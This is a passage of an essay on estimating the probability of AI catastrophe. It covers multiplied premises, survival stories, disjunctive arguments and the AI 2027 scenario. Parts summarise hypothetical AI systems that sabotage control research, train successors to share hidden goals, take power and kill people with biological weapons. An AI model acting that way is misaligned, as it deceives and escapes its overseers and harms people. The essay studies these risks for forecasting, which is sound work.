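The short version also came to about 5%, but this isn't independent support for the long one, because Carlsmith had grown used to thinking in six premises and deliberately made the versions agree. A better test would be to give each version to different people.

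### What superforecasters made of the six premises

Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, reports how a group of them assessed his argument. They worked alone, then discussed the questions as a team and revised their answers. The table compares their final median estimates, from May 2023, with his original ones.

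| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Systems are possible | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and the last three much lower ones. Combining their figures for the first three with his for the last three gives 10%, while the opposite combination gives 0.1%. Splitting the argument shows that they disagree about what happens once dangerous systems are in use, which comparing their overall estimates of 5% and 1% could not reveal. Part of the gap isn't about forecasting, since Carlsmith regards the last premise as largely an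 ethical question.

Their overall estimate was five times the product of their medians. A group's medians can produce such a gap even if every member is consistent, so the gap isn't proof of the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose three people estimate the probabilities of two steps as 10% and 90%, 90% and 10%, and 20% and 20%. Multiplying each person's estimates gives 9%, 9% and 4%, with a median of 9%. But the median for each step is 20%, and the product of those medians is only 4%.

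The answers of individual forecasters are a better test, and Carlsmith published those from the first round. Seventeen people gave one clear figure for every premise and for the total. In 13 cases, the total equals the product of the premise figures, to within rounding. Most of the seventeen probably multiplied their figures and wrote down the result, so their totals can't show what probability they would have given if asked for it directly.

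Of the other four, three gave a total above their product and one gave a total below it. The two widest gaps were a total of 15% against a product of 0.4%, and 5% against 0.007%. In both cases the total equals that person's answer for the fifth premise, so they may have misunderstood the last question. The survey included a question about whether multiplying gave a different answer from estimating the probability of catastrophe directly, so forecasters whose totals match their products may have checked and found no conflict.

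The superforecasters also answered a question that came closer to a direct estimate. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities across the board, existed by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that loss of control of it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. They gave AGI a 40% chance of existing by 2070. Together these figures imply a risk of 2.4%, which is 12 times the product of their medians for the six premises. A higher answer was reasonable because the question allowed 130 more years and didn't require the catastrophe to follow Carlsmith's six steps, but it is unclear how much higher it should have been.

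Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how much to trust their forecasting record when the questions were about the distant future.

### Asking how humanity survives

The opposite method is to ask what would have to come true for humanity to avoid catastrophe. Liron Shapira, who hosts debates about AI doom, uses a list of 11 claims, such as "AI won't be a physical threat", and thinks anyone who doesn't expect doom must accept at least one of them. A forum writer who worked through the list after debating Shapira arrived at a 2.76% chance of doom.

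The writer gave probabilities of 15% to 50% to five ways to avoid doom, including a 20% chance that people can align a superintelligent system with their wishes. Three others got 1% each. The chance that all eight fail is 18%. The list also includes the claim that peace will follow once people have solved alignment, which the writer gave an 80% chance. If we count the failure of that claim as another requirement for doom, the total falls to 3.7%, which is much closer to the writer's answer.

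That extra step shouldn't be multiplied with the others. An unaligned system can cause a catastrophe whether or not an aligned one would have brought peace. Trouble after successful alignment is another route to disaster, so including it should raise the total probability slightly instead of dividing it by five. The list was meant to make the case for doom easier to examine, but it contains the second error Yudkowsky describes.

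Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, organise the question more carefully. They describe four ways humanity could survive for the next few thousand years:

- scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful
- humanity bans the research that would make it so
- extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity
- people can reliably detect and disable any system that wants to

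Catastrophe requires all four stories to fail. A forecaster estimates the chance that each story works if the earlier ones have failed, then multiplies the four chances of failure. The table shows the results for five imaginary people.

| Forecaster | Barriers | Ban | Goals | Detection | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
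| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues' strong optimist puts the chance of survival at 99.99%, about three times the pessimist's 34%. They write that the optimist thinks survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but that figure is the ratio between the two estimates of catastrophe.

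They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%, because a lower figure requires high confidence in particular survival stories. For example, someone who gives the first two stories a combined 80% chance must give the last two a combined chance of more than 75%, if the first two fail, to keep the risk below 5%.

This method shifts the task of supplying a story to the sceptic. A sceptic can respond to Carlsmith's argument by picking out a weak premise and calling the rest speculation, but responding to the four survival stories means saying which one will come true and defending it against specific objections. One objection to a ban, for instance, is that it would have to hold for thousands of years although every country would gain by breaking it. "Somebody will stop it" then looks like a scenario with steps of its own. Yudkowsky made a similar point about the UN commission that was supposed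 to keep nanotechnology safe.

The arithmetic doesn't change, however. Cappelen and colleagues note that denying any premise of a similar argument for doom produces a survival story. Carlsmith had done the same with his own six premises, and the chance of avoiding the catastrophe came out at about 95%, as it should.

Both methods therefore calculate the risk of catastrophe by multiplying probabilities, so both are open to the multiple-stage fallacy. A person who gives each of four survival stories a 2% chance should put the risk at 92%. If 2% feels overconfident and they say 10% instead, they get 66%. Adding more survival stories at 10% each would lower it further. Asking about survival may put pressure on optimists, but pessimists who avoid very low probabilities can still end up with a lower risk estimate than their beliefs imply.

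### Survival stories that nobody thought of

In a published reply, Dung argues that the survival method tends to overestimate the risk because it overlooks ways to survive. One example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, most of which don't share human goals and which humans may not be overseeing in any normal sense. No single system can take over because the others would stop it, much as no single person has been able to destroy humanity.

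Cappelen and colleagues had mentioned such a world and counted it as a special case of detecting and disabling dangerous systems. They also suggested that readers could add a category for other survival stories. Dung replies that a scenario affects the estimate only if the forecaster has considered it, even when one of the categories logically includes it. Dung also argues that nobody can estimate the probability of "everything else" without some idea of what it contains.

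The mechanics who gave too little weight to "all other problems" support the first point, since they neglected causes they knew well. The second point is too strong. A mechanic with good records could learn that a fifth of breakdowns have causes missing from the diagram, even without being able to name the next such cause. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such records, so Dung is probably right that any figure they gave for the remainder would be close to a guess.

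The same criticism applies in reverse to arguments for doom, which overlook ways for things to go wrong. Dung therefore proposes using both methods. If the listed routes to catastrophe exclude one another, as do the listed ways to survive, then:

P(listed routes to catastrophe) ≤ P(catastrophe) ≤ 1 − P(listed ways to survive)

The first list gives a lower bound on the risk and the second an upper bound, but only if the estimates for the listed items are right. Someone who overestimates the probability of every survival story can get an "upper bound" below the true risk.

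### Many routes to ruin

Nate Soares puts the chance that AI will ruin humanity within our lifetimes at more than 90%. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he argues that survival requires many things to go right, in reply to people who had assumed that his estimate depended on a long chain of unlikely events. For example, a leading company must have enough time to make its system safe, researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, managers must be able to tell real solutions from false ones, and nobody can leak the technology. Soares lists about 15 such conditions, and failing any one of them could be enough for ruin.

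Soares sees that this argument is open to the same objection as Silver's forecast, with survival in place of Trump's nomination. The conditions are connected, because a civilisation competent enough to meet one would probably meet others. Some could also make up for others. For example, an excellent technical solution could make good management less important. Soares concedes that survival must therefore be more likely than the product of the separate chances, and that listing more problems can't push its probability below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. His pessimism then depends mostly on one judgment, that humanity will handle AI about as badly as he thinks the US government handled COVID-19.

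The list also assumes a step that others dispute. In a comment on the post, titotal objects that Soares treats an escaped AI's victory over humanity as nearly certain without stating it as a premise. This step is close to Carlsmith's fifth premise, to which he gave 40% and the superforecasters gave 5%. An argument that ruin has many routes can leave out a step that every route shares, which is the danger Carlsmith saw in using few premises. If every route in Soares's argument requires an AI system to defeat humanity, and that has a 5% chance, the total probability cannot exceed 5%, however many routes there are.

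*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a forum post by TFD, describes the further risk that overestimating each of many routes inflates the total probability, as in the example of the twenty dull paths. TFD observes that people seldom do this sum openly. They more often call the case for doom "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several routes would be enough, and leave the listener to imagine a large total.

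### Running both calculations

Splitting a scenario into steps biases estimates against whichever outcome needs every step, if people avoid high probabilities and update too little. It could therefore reverse a preference for good stories instead of removing it. A takeover divides easily into steps because it has a plot, while a gradual loss of control has no obvious stages, so a forecaster may judge it as a whole.

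Suppose the takeover and the slow scenario each require six developments, and each development has an 80% chance if the earlier ones have happened. Both scenarios then have a probability of 26%. A forecaster who splits only the takeover into steps, and cautiously gives each step 70%, will estimate its probability at 12%. If the same forecaster correctly judges the slow scenario at 26%, it will seem more than twice as likely as the takeover. A fair comparison would split both scenarios to a similar degree. Nobody appears to have tested how much this affects AI experts' estimates.

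The chosen list can also omit the slow scenario entirely. Carlsmith's total excludes catastrophes in which AI doesn't seek power, so anyone who quotes it as the whole risk from AI gives those catastrophes no weight. The four survival stories can miss them too, because a forecaster could count a world in which people gradually lose influence to obedient AI as a success for alignment. Cappelen and colleagues count losing the ability to make meaningful choices as a failure to survive, but they don't count AI having political control over people who remain free in their private lives, which many writers on gradual disempowerment would call a catastrophe.

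Using both methods can expose contradictions, as long as the deadline and the definition of catastrophe are the same. Imagine a forecaster who gives takeover 8%, gradual loss of control 6% and deliberate misuse of AI 4%, and considers them mutually exclusive. The risk must be at least 18%. The next day, the forecaster gives the four survival stories 50%, 20%, 60% and 40%, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. The chance that all four fail is:

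0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 9.6%

The risk can't be both at least 18% and at most 9.6%. The forecaster may have found the three catastrophes too convincing after reading about them, or may have assigned about 50% to some survival stories for lack of a better idea. Scaling the figures until they agree would hide the problem, as it did for the experts on Canada. The forecaster has to go back to the individual steps and ask what supports each one.

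If the two calculations don't conflict, they will usually leave some probability unassigned. A forecaster whose listed catastrophes add up to 5% and whose listed ways to survive add up to 80% has left 15% for futures on neither list. Some of those futures may be catastrophes without a coherent story, and others may be undramatic ways of surviving, but neither calculation shows how to divide the 15% between them.

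## How can forecasters use AI scenarios without being misled by them?

Before forecasters can add up the probabilities of different routes to an AI catastrophe, or multiply the probabilities of the steps in one, somebody has to think of those routes and steps. Writing a detailed scenario is one way to find them, but reading it may make its route seem too likely. The best-known recent example is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

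### A story with two endings

*AI 2027* begins in mid-2025, shortly after its publication. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI systems mainly to speed up its own AI research. China steals the company's leading model early in 2027. That year, OpenBrain's systems progress from automating programming to outperforming people at every mental task, because each generation helps build the next. They also develop goals of their own, and the company notices signs that they are sabotaging research meant to keep them under control. Somebody resigns and leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down.

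In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on. The AI systems train their successors to share their goals, and governments and companies come to rely on AI for everything. By 2030, people still officially approve some decisions but have little real power. The AI then kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI. This works, although the company can't be sure at the time that it will.

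The scenario has nearly every feature of a story, including rivals with clear motives, a decisive vote and an ending. In the race version, people have already lost control before the weapons appear. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the team considered the outcome "overdetermined" by that point and chose a biological weapon as one specific mechanism. Adding that detail can therefore only lower the scenario's probability, though many readers probably remember it best.

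### What the authors gained from detail

AI 2027 presents its scenario as a best guess and aims for predictive accuracy, although it also calls the task impossible. It says the attempt was still useful because writing out the whole sequence revealed missed questions and connections, and sometimes changed judgments about how likely something was. It adds that concrete predictions let other people check later who was right.

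Lifland told AXRP about a gap that the writing exposed. The team tried to write a happy ending in which making AI safe took longer than two or three months, but they never found a version that seemed realistic because they couldn't justify the international politics it required. A forecaster who only assigned a probability to "humanity slows down and solves the problem" might not have noticed this difficulty. The team's difficulty is informative because they could identify a specific obstacle and hadn't merely failed to think of a plot.

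Lifland also explained why a realistic scenario can't just follow the most likely path. Suppose that some startling event has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the likeliest development will leave it out every time, yet the chance that it happens at least once in three years is:

1 − 0.97³⁶ = 67%

A believable history of three years should therefore contain some events that were individually unlikely. Lifland thinks that *AI 2027* probably has too few. Dramatic events can make a scenario more realistic, but a reader can't tell from the text which events the authors expect and which stand in for something equally surprising. For example, the team had to choose goals for the AI, and Lifland recalled giving their choice a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. The full story of the race ending could not be more likely than that, even if everything else in it were certain.

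Lifland said the team hoped that a scenario would feel "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, and Lifland believes this contributed a great deal to the scenario's success. Livelier prose adds no evidence, so it would be a mistake to judge the final version more probable than the drafts because it is more engaging.

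The finished story was also hard to revise. When the team began, 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could do all human work. His median had moved later by the time they published, but changing the story's dates by a year or two would have meant a lot of rewriting, so they made few such changes. Figures for computing power were much easier to adjust. The more tightly the parts of a scenario fit together, the more work it takes to change one when the evidence changes. The date forecasts published alongside the story mostly explained the team's reasoning and did not determine the plot, so a reader who takes them for the calculation behind the story will think it rests on more analysis than it does.

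The title also confused readers. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Someone could give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think it 80% likely that the milestone will come after 2027. Readers who took the title as a firm prediction made much the same mistake as those who took the highest climate pathway for "business as usual".

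### The record so far

Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021. According to *AI 2027*, it correctly predicted four developments more than a year before ChatGPT appeared:

- AI systems that work through a problem in writing before answering
- better answers from spending more computing power on each question
- sweeping controls on exports of AI chips
- training runs that cost $100 million

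Kokotajlo and colleagues say the 2021 scenario also got many things wrong, but they don't count the failures, so the list gives no success rate. There is also a selection effect. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project to produce a promised sequel, and a scenario that had failed completely would probably not have had one.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the newer scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened. This count is fuller than the earlier one, and again comes from the scenario's own authors. The table shows three of these figures.

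| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a programming test by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded in February 2026 that progress on the quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, their figure was closer to 75%. In February, weighting every prediction equally instead of grouping them by type gave 75% or 84%, depending on the kind of average, though they trusted those figures less. They judged that most of the predictions without numbers were on pace.

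The group's forecasts have moved both later and earlier since then. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of programming three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made their estimates slightly earlier still in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026).

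The largest change came in November. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if METR is right, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which puts reality five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, 2027 will bring AI that a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

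Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had implied a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. On this measure, a story from early 2025 has so far been more accurate than a mathematical model from August 2026, but one comparison between two products of the same team doesn't show that stories forecast better than models.

All of these checks concern the speed of technology and business. The authors themselves say that their predictions up to the end of 2026 mostly extend existing trends and are much better grounded than the rest. Good predictions about revenue and computing power say little about whether AI systems will hide their goals or seize control. A forecaster can allow for this by splitting the scenario in two. Suppose someone gave very fast progress a 20% chance, and takeover a 30% chance if progress was that fast:

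0.2 × 0.3 = 6%

If the news of 2026 raises the chance of very fast progress to 70%, the risk from this route rises to 21%. That increase is large and reasonable, but forecasters should keep the chance of takeover given such progress at 30% until they have evidence about takeover itself.

### Too many numbers, too few steps

Ben Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, argues in *The Doom Franchise* (2026) that charts, numbers and simulations give predictions of doom an "illusory objectivity". He compares AI scenarios with warnings about overpopulation. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth* then supported similar fears with a computer simulation.

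*AI 2027* displays a panel of figures beside its text, including 38 gigawatts of power for AI worldwide and $35 billion of revenue for OpenBrain in 2026. These figures may make the scenario look better supported, but Recht cites no experiment on whether such figures change readers' estimates.

One error in the material illustrates his point. A published graph showed how long a programming task AI would be able to complete, but its curve was wrong. Progress up to early 2026 was at 66% of the pace predicted by that curve, but at 104% of the pace predicted by a central path from the model itself. Readers could not have spotted the error from the graph's appearance, but the graph was specific enough to be corrected, which a vague prediction of rapid progress would not have been.

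Recht also calls these scenarios "design documents, not forecasts". In his view, their writers collect the plans of engineers, executives and investors, which companies with trillions of dollars then carry out. This is a good reason not to be too impressed by correct predictions about training costs. But company plans don't explain the prediction about export controls, which depended on governments. And a forecast based on somebody's plans is still a forecast, because plans often fail. The objection is most useful as a warning about the catastrophe itself, because knowing what companies intend to build doesn't tell a forecaster whether they will lose control of it.

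The physicist and science-fiction writer Shahin Kaveh makes nearly the opposite complaint in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026), that extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on how AI acquires dangerous goals, then deal with the killing in "two or three vague paragraphs". Moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation would take a long time, and somebody might detect the preparations for a worldwide attack. Kaveh thinks writers overlook such obstacles because they picture the world as a chessboard on which the cleverer player always wins.

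Adding the missing steps could show whether the attack is possible, though it could not make the attack more probable. It would also remind readers how much has to go right for the AI, which is easy to miss in a short account. Writers could have specialists in biology and logistics check a full version, and ask forecasters only about the broader outcome. Kaveh's doubts apply most strongly to an AI that has to prepare in secret. But in the race ending, the AI already runs the economy, and Lifland told AXRP that the AI is in no rush and waits until it can survive without people.

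Details can also make a scenario too easy to dismiss. The psychologist Steven Pinker, a sceptic of AI doomsday scenarios since at least 2018, opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) with the passage about biological weapons, under the heading "Really? Really?" He adds that Alexander has put the chance of AI extinguishing humanity at between one in five and one in three. That estimate covers every way it could happen, so a reader who finds the weapons absurd has a reason to doubt one route but still has to consider the others. Lifland acknowledged that including strange events gives critics more ammunition, even though some will probably happen.

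### Separating the writers from the estimators

People who have spent a year working out how a catastrophe could happen may be poor judges of its probability. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes having one group develop the scenarios and another estimate their probabilities.

Their model is a US government programme for terrorism insurance. It asked insurers to imagine a car bomb containing radioactive caesium and 100 pounds of explosive at a particular street corner in Atlanta, at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. Insurers were asked to estimate how much they would have to pay, but not how likely the attack was. Precise details are useful for estimating losses, which depend on which buildings are nearby and which way the wind is blowing.

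Carpenter and colleagues want estimates of both loss and probability for AI catastrophes. Their process has six steps:

1. An agency, such as an insurer, a non-profit or a government body, writes a narrative of one catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters, whose job is to price risks, estimates the probability of the catastrophe over a given period and the losses if it happens.
3. In the meantime, the underwriters also take account of real events.
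4. The agency combines all the estimates into a new figure for the total known risk.
5. It publishes the narrative and the figures.
6. It writes another narrative, and the cycle repeats.

In one example, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in twenty New York subway cars on a winter morning. Each new narrative describes a catastrophe that nobody had imagined before, so the process directly addresses the tendency to neglect undescribed possibilities.

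Carpenter and colleagues use a mathematical model to compare this process with the work of analysts who don't write scenarios. For each catastrophe, the expected yearly loss that such an analyst misses is:

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

Here λ is the catastrophe's expected yearly rate, ξ is the average loss when it happens, and π is the chance that the analyst would have thought of it anyway. If λ is 0.5%, ξ is $400 billion, and π is 25%, the expected loss is $2 billion a year, and the analyst misses $1.5 billion of it on average.

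In the model, analysts who don't speculate also underestimate how widely losses could vary, and speculation helps most in the early rounds because the other analysts may gradually learn about the same risks by themselves.

These results come from the model's equations, not from observing real underwriters. The model also assumes that underwriters' mistakes about losses average out to zero. If a well-told story raises every underwriter's estimate, the mistakes won't cancel, and the process could replace an underestimate with an overestimate. Carpenter and colleagues discuss "hyperanxiety", in which underwriters exaggerate an extreme risk, and expect the process to temper excessive pessimism, but only a trial with people could show whether it does.

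Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers and underwriters independent, which at least stops people from rating their own plots. But the underwriters still read the narrative, which is meant to be "thick" with causal detail, the kind that raised the forecasters' estimates in Istanbul. An agency could check for this effect by asking a third group, which has read no narrative, for the probability of the general outcome. If the underwriters gave the subway attack a higher probability than the third group gave to any terrorist attack using AI, the agency would know that something had gone wrong.

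The estimates are also hard to add up. An attack on exactly twenty subway cars on a particular morning has almost no chance of happening, but if underwriters instead rate "something like this", similar narratives will overlap and the sum will count some of the same risk twice. The agency would have to state which other attacks count as the same catastrophe.

The process also favours scenarios with a plot. By definition, its narratives have actors whose actions link one event to the next, and they lead to a sudden large loss. The model excludes slow changes in risk by design, so an agency could repeat the cycle many times without considering a gradual loss of control. To correct this, the agency would need to add a different kind of entry, such as a decline in people's influence over thirty years, and underwriters would need a way to estimate harm that does not occur on a specific date.

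### Simpler precautions

A forecaster working alone can take precautions that require less effort, though the evidence for them is mostly indirect. One is to estimate the probability of the outcome before reading the scenario. This doesn't make the story less persuasive, and estimating the parts of a problem first has helped in some experiments and not in others. But it gives the forecaster an earlier figure to compare with the new one, as it did for the experts in Tetlock's exercises who went back to their original figures. If the estimate has changed, writing down which fact changed it helps the forecaster tell whether they learned something or were swayed by the story. Learning that AI could speed up AI research is a reason to revise an estimate, but being able to picture the outcome is not.

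Forecasters can also guard against being misled by describing rival scenarios at equal length. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, which describes several plans for the future of AI. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, points out that the least "lurid" plan, Plan S, gets only a few short paragraphs. Under that plan life continues much as it always has. The group may have kept the description short because they consider the plan unrealistic, but the lack of detail could itself make it seem unrealistic to readers.

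Giving every scenario equal length may matter less than including each one. In the fault-tree experiments, people gave a cause listed only by name about as much weight as one with full details, so leaving a scenario out is probably worse than describing it briefly. Equal length could also suggest that all the scenarios are equally likely. The baseball study better supports a more demanding exercise, in which forecasters explain for themselves how a believable rival outcome could happen.

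Including plotless scenarios has stronger support, because both mechanics and doctors gave too little weight to familiar possibilities that weren't on their lists. But asking people to imagine something they find hard to picture can make it seem less likely, and unusual examples can lower the estimate for a whole category. So it is probably safer to list a gradual loss of control separately, explain its causes one by one, and ask for its probability than to mention it as an example of "other AI catastrophes".

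Finally, forecasters can check their answers for contradictions by asking themselves questions that run from broad to narrow. The table shows a hypothetical person's answers before and after reading a scenario like the race ending.

| By 2050 | Before reading | After reading |
|---|---|---|
| Humans permanently lose control to AI | 6% | 7% |
| They lose control and AI kills almost everyone | 3% | 5% |
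| AI does so with a biological weapon | 1% | 4% |

Both sets of answers obey the conjunction rule, so a simple check for contradictions would miss the problem, which appears in the gaps between the rows. Before reading the story, this person gave a 2% chance to AI killing almost everyone by some other means, and afterwards only 1%. Their chance of losing control without mass death fell from 3% to 2%. A story about one weapon is no reason to think the alternatives have become so much less likely.

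### Asking an AI model instead

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI model called Jev for bias. Developers can build Jev into other software to make quick decisions. It chooses from a list of answers and gives a probability for each, rather than writing text. An AI model might seem a natural choice for an unbiased judge because it doesn't get bored or frightened and can answer the same question hundreds of times.

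The researchers gave Jev a classic conjunction problem, which asks whether a person is more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. Jev correctly chose the job alone in all 500 trials. When they gave it an edited version with the same logical structure, it chose the wrong answer in all 500 trials, with an average confidence of about 95%.

Repeating one question 500 times shows that an answer is stable, but still tests only one question. Imperatrice and colleagues therefore wrote 30 more scenarios and collected 15,000 further answers. Jev was wrong in 54% of these answers, slightly worse than tossing a coin. It was always right on eleven scenarios and always wrong on nine. It was also right more often when the single event was listed before the combination (52%) than when it was listed after (40%). In two scenarios, reversing the order changed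 Jev's accuracy from 0% to 100%.

A likely explanation is that Jev's training data included the classic problem or discussions of it, though Imperatrice and colleagues say their results don't prove this. Either way, a forecaster can't assume that a model that answers the classic problem correctly will apply the same rule to a new AI scenario.

Jev's errors may not be typical of models that can reason at length. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of language models questions from well-known psychology experiments. On ten questions about beliefs, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro gave two correct answers and the later Gemini 1.5 Pro gave ten. Telling models to think like a rational investor improved their answers modestly. These models are several generations old, and current ones are far more capable. But the high scores may partly reflect familiarity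 with the experiments, as Jev's perfect score may have.

A language model, like a person, could always follow the conjunction rule and still rate a scenario as more likely because it makes a good story. Language models are trained on human writing, including the novels, essays and film scripts that may have shaped the experts' views. If a model and a group of researchers both rate takeover as the most likely catastrophe, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached that view independently.

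Models may be more useful as experimental subjects than as judges. A researcher could run the proposed comparison of stories and plain reports on separate copies of a model, varying the scenarios, wording and answer order. This would cost much less than recruiting hundreds of experts. Forecasters could then use the models whose estimates shift least to look for contradictions in their own answers, or to suggest routes to catastrophe that nobody has listed. They would still need other evidence to decide how likely each route is.
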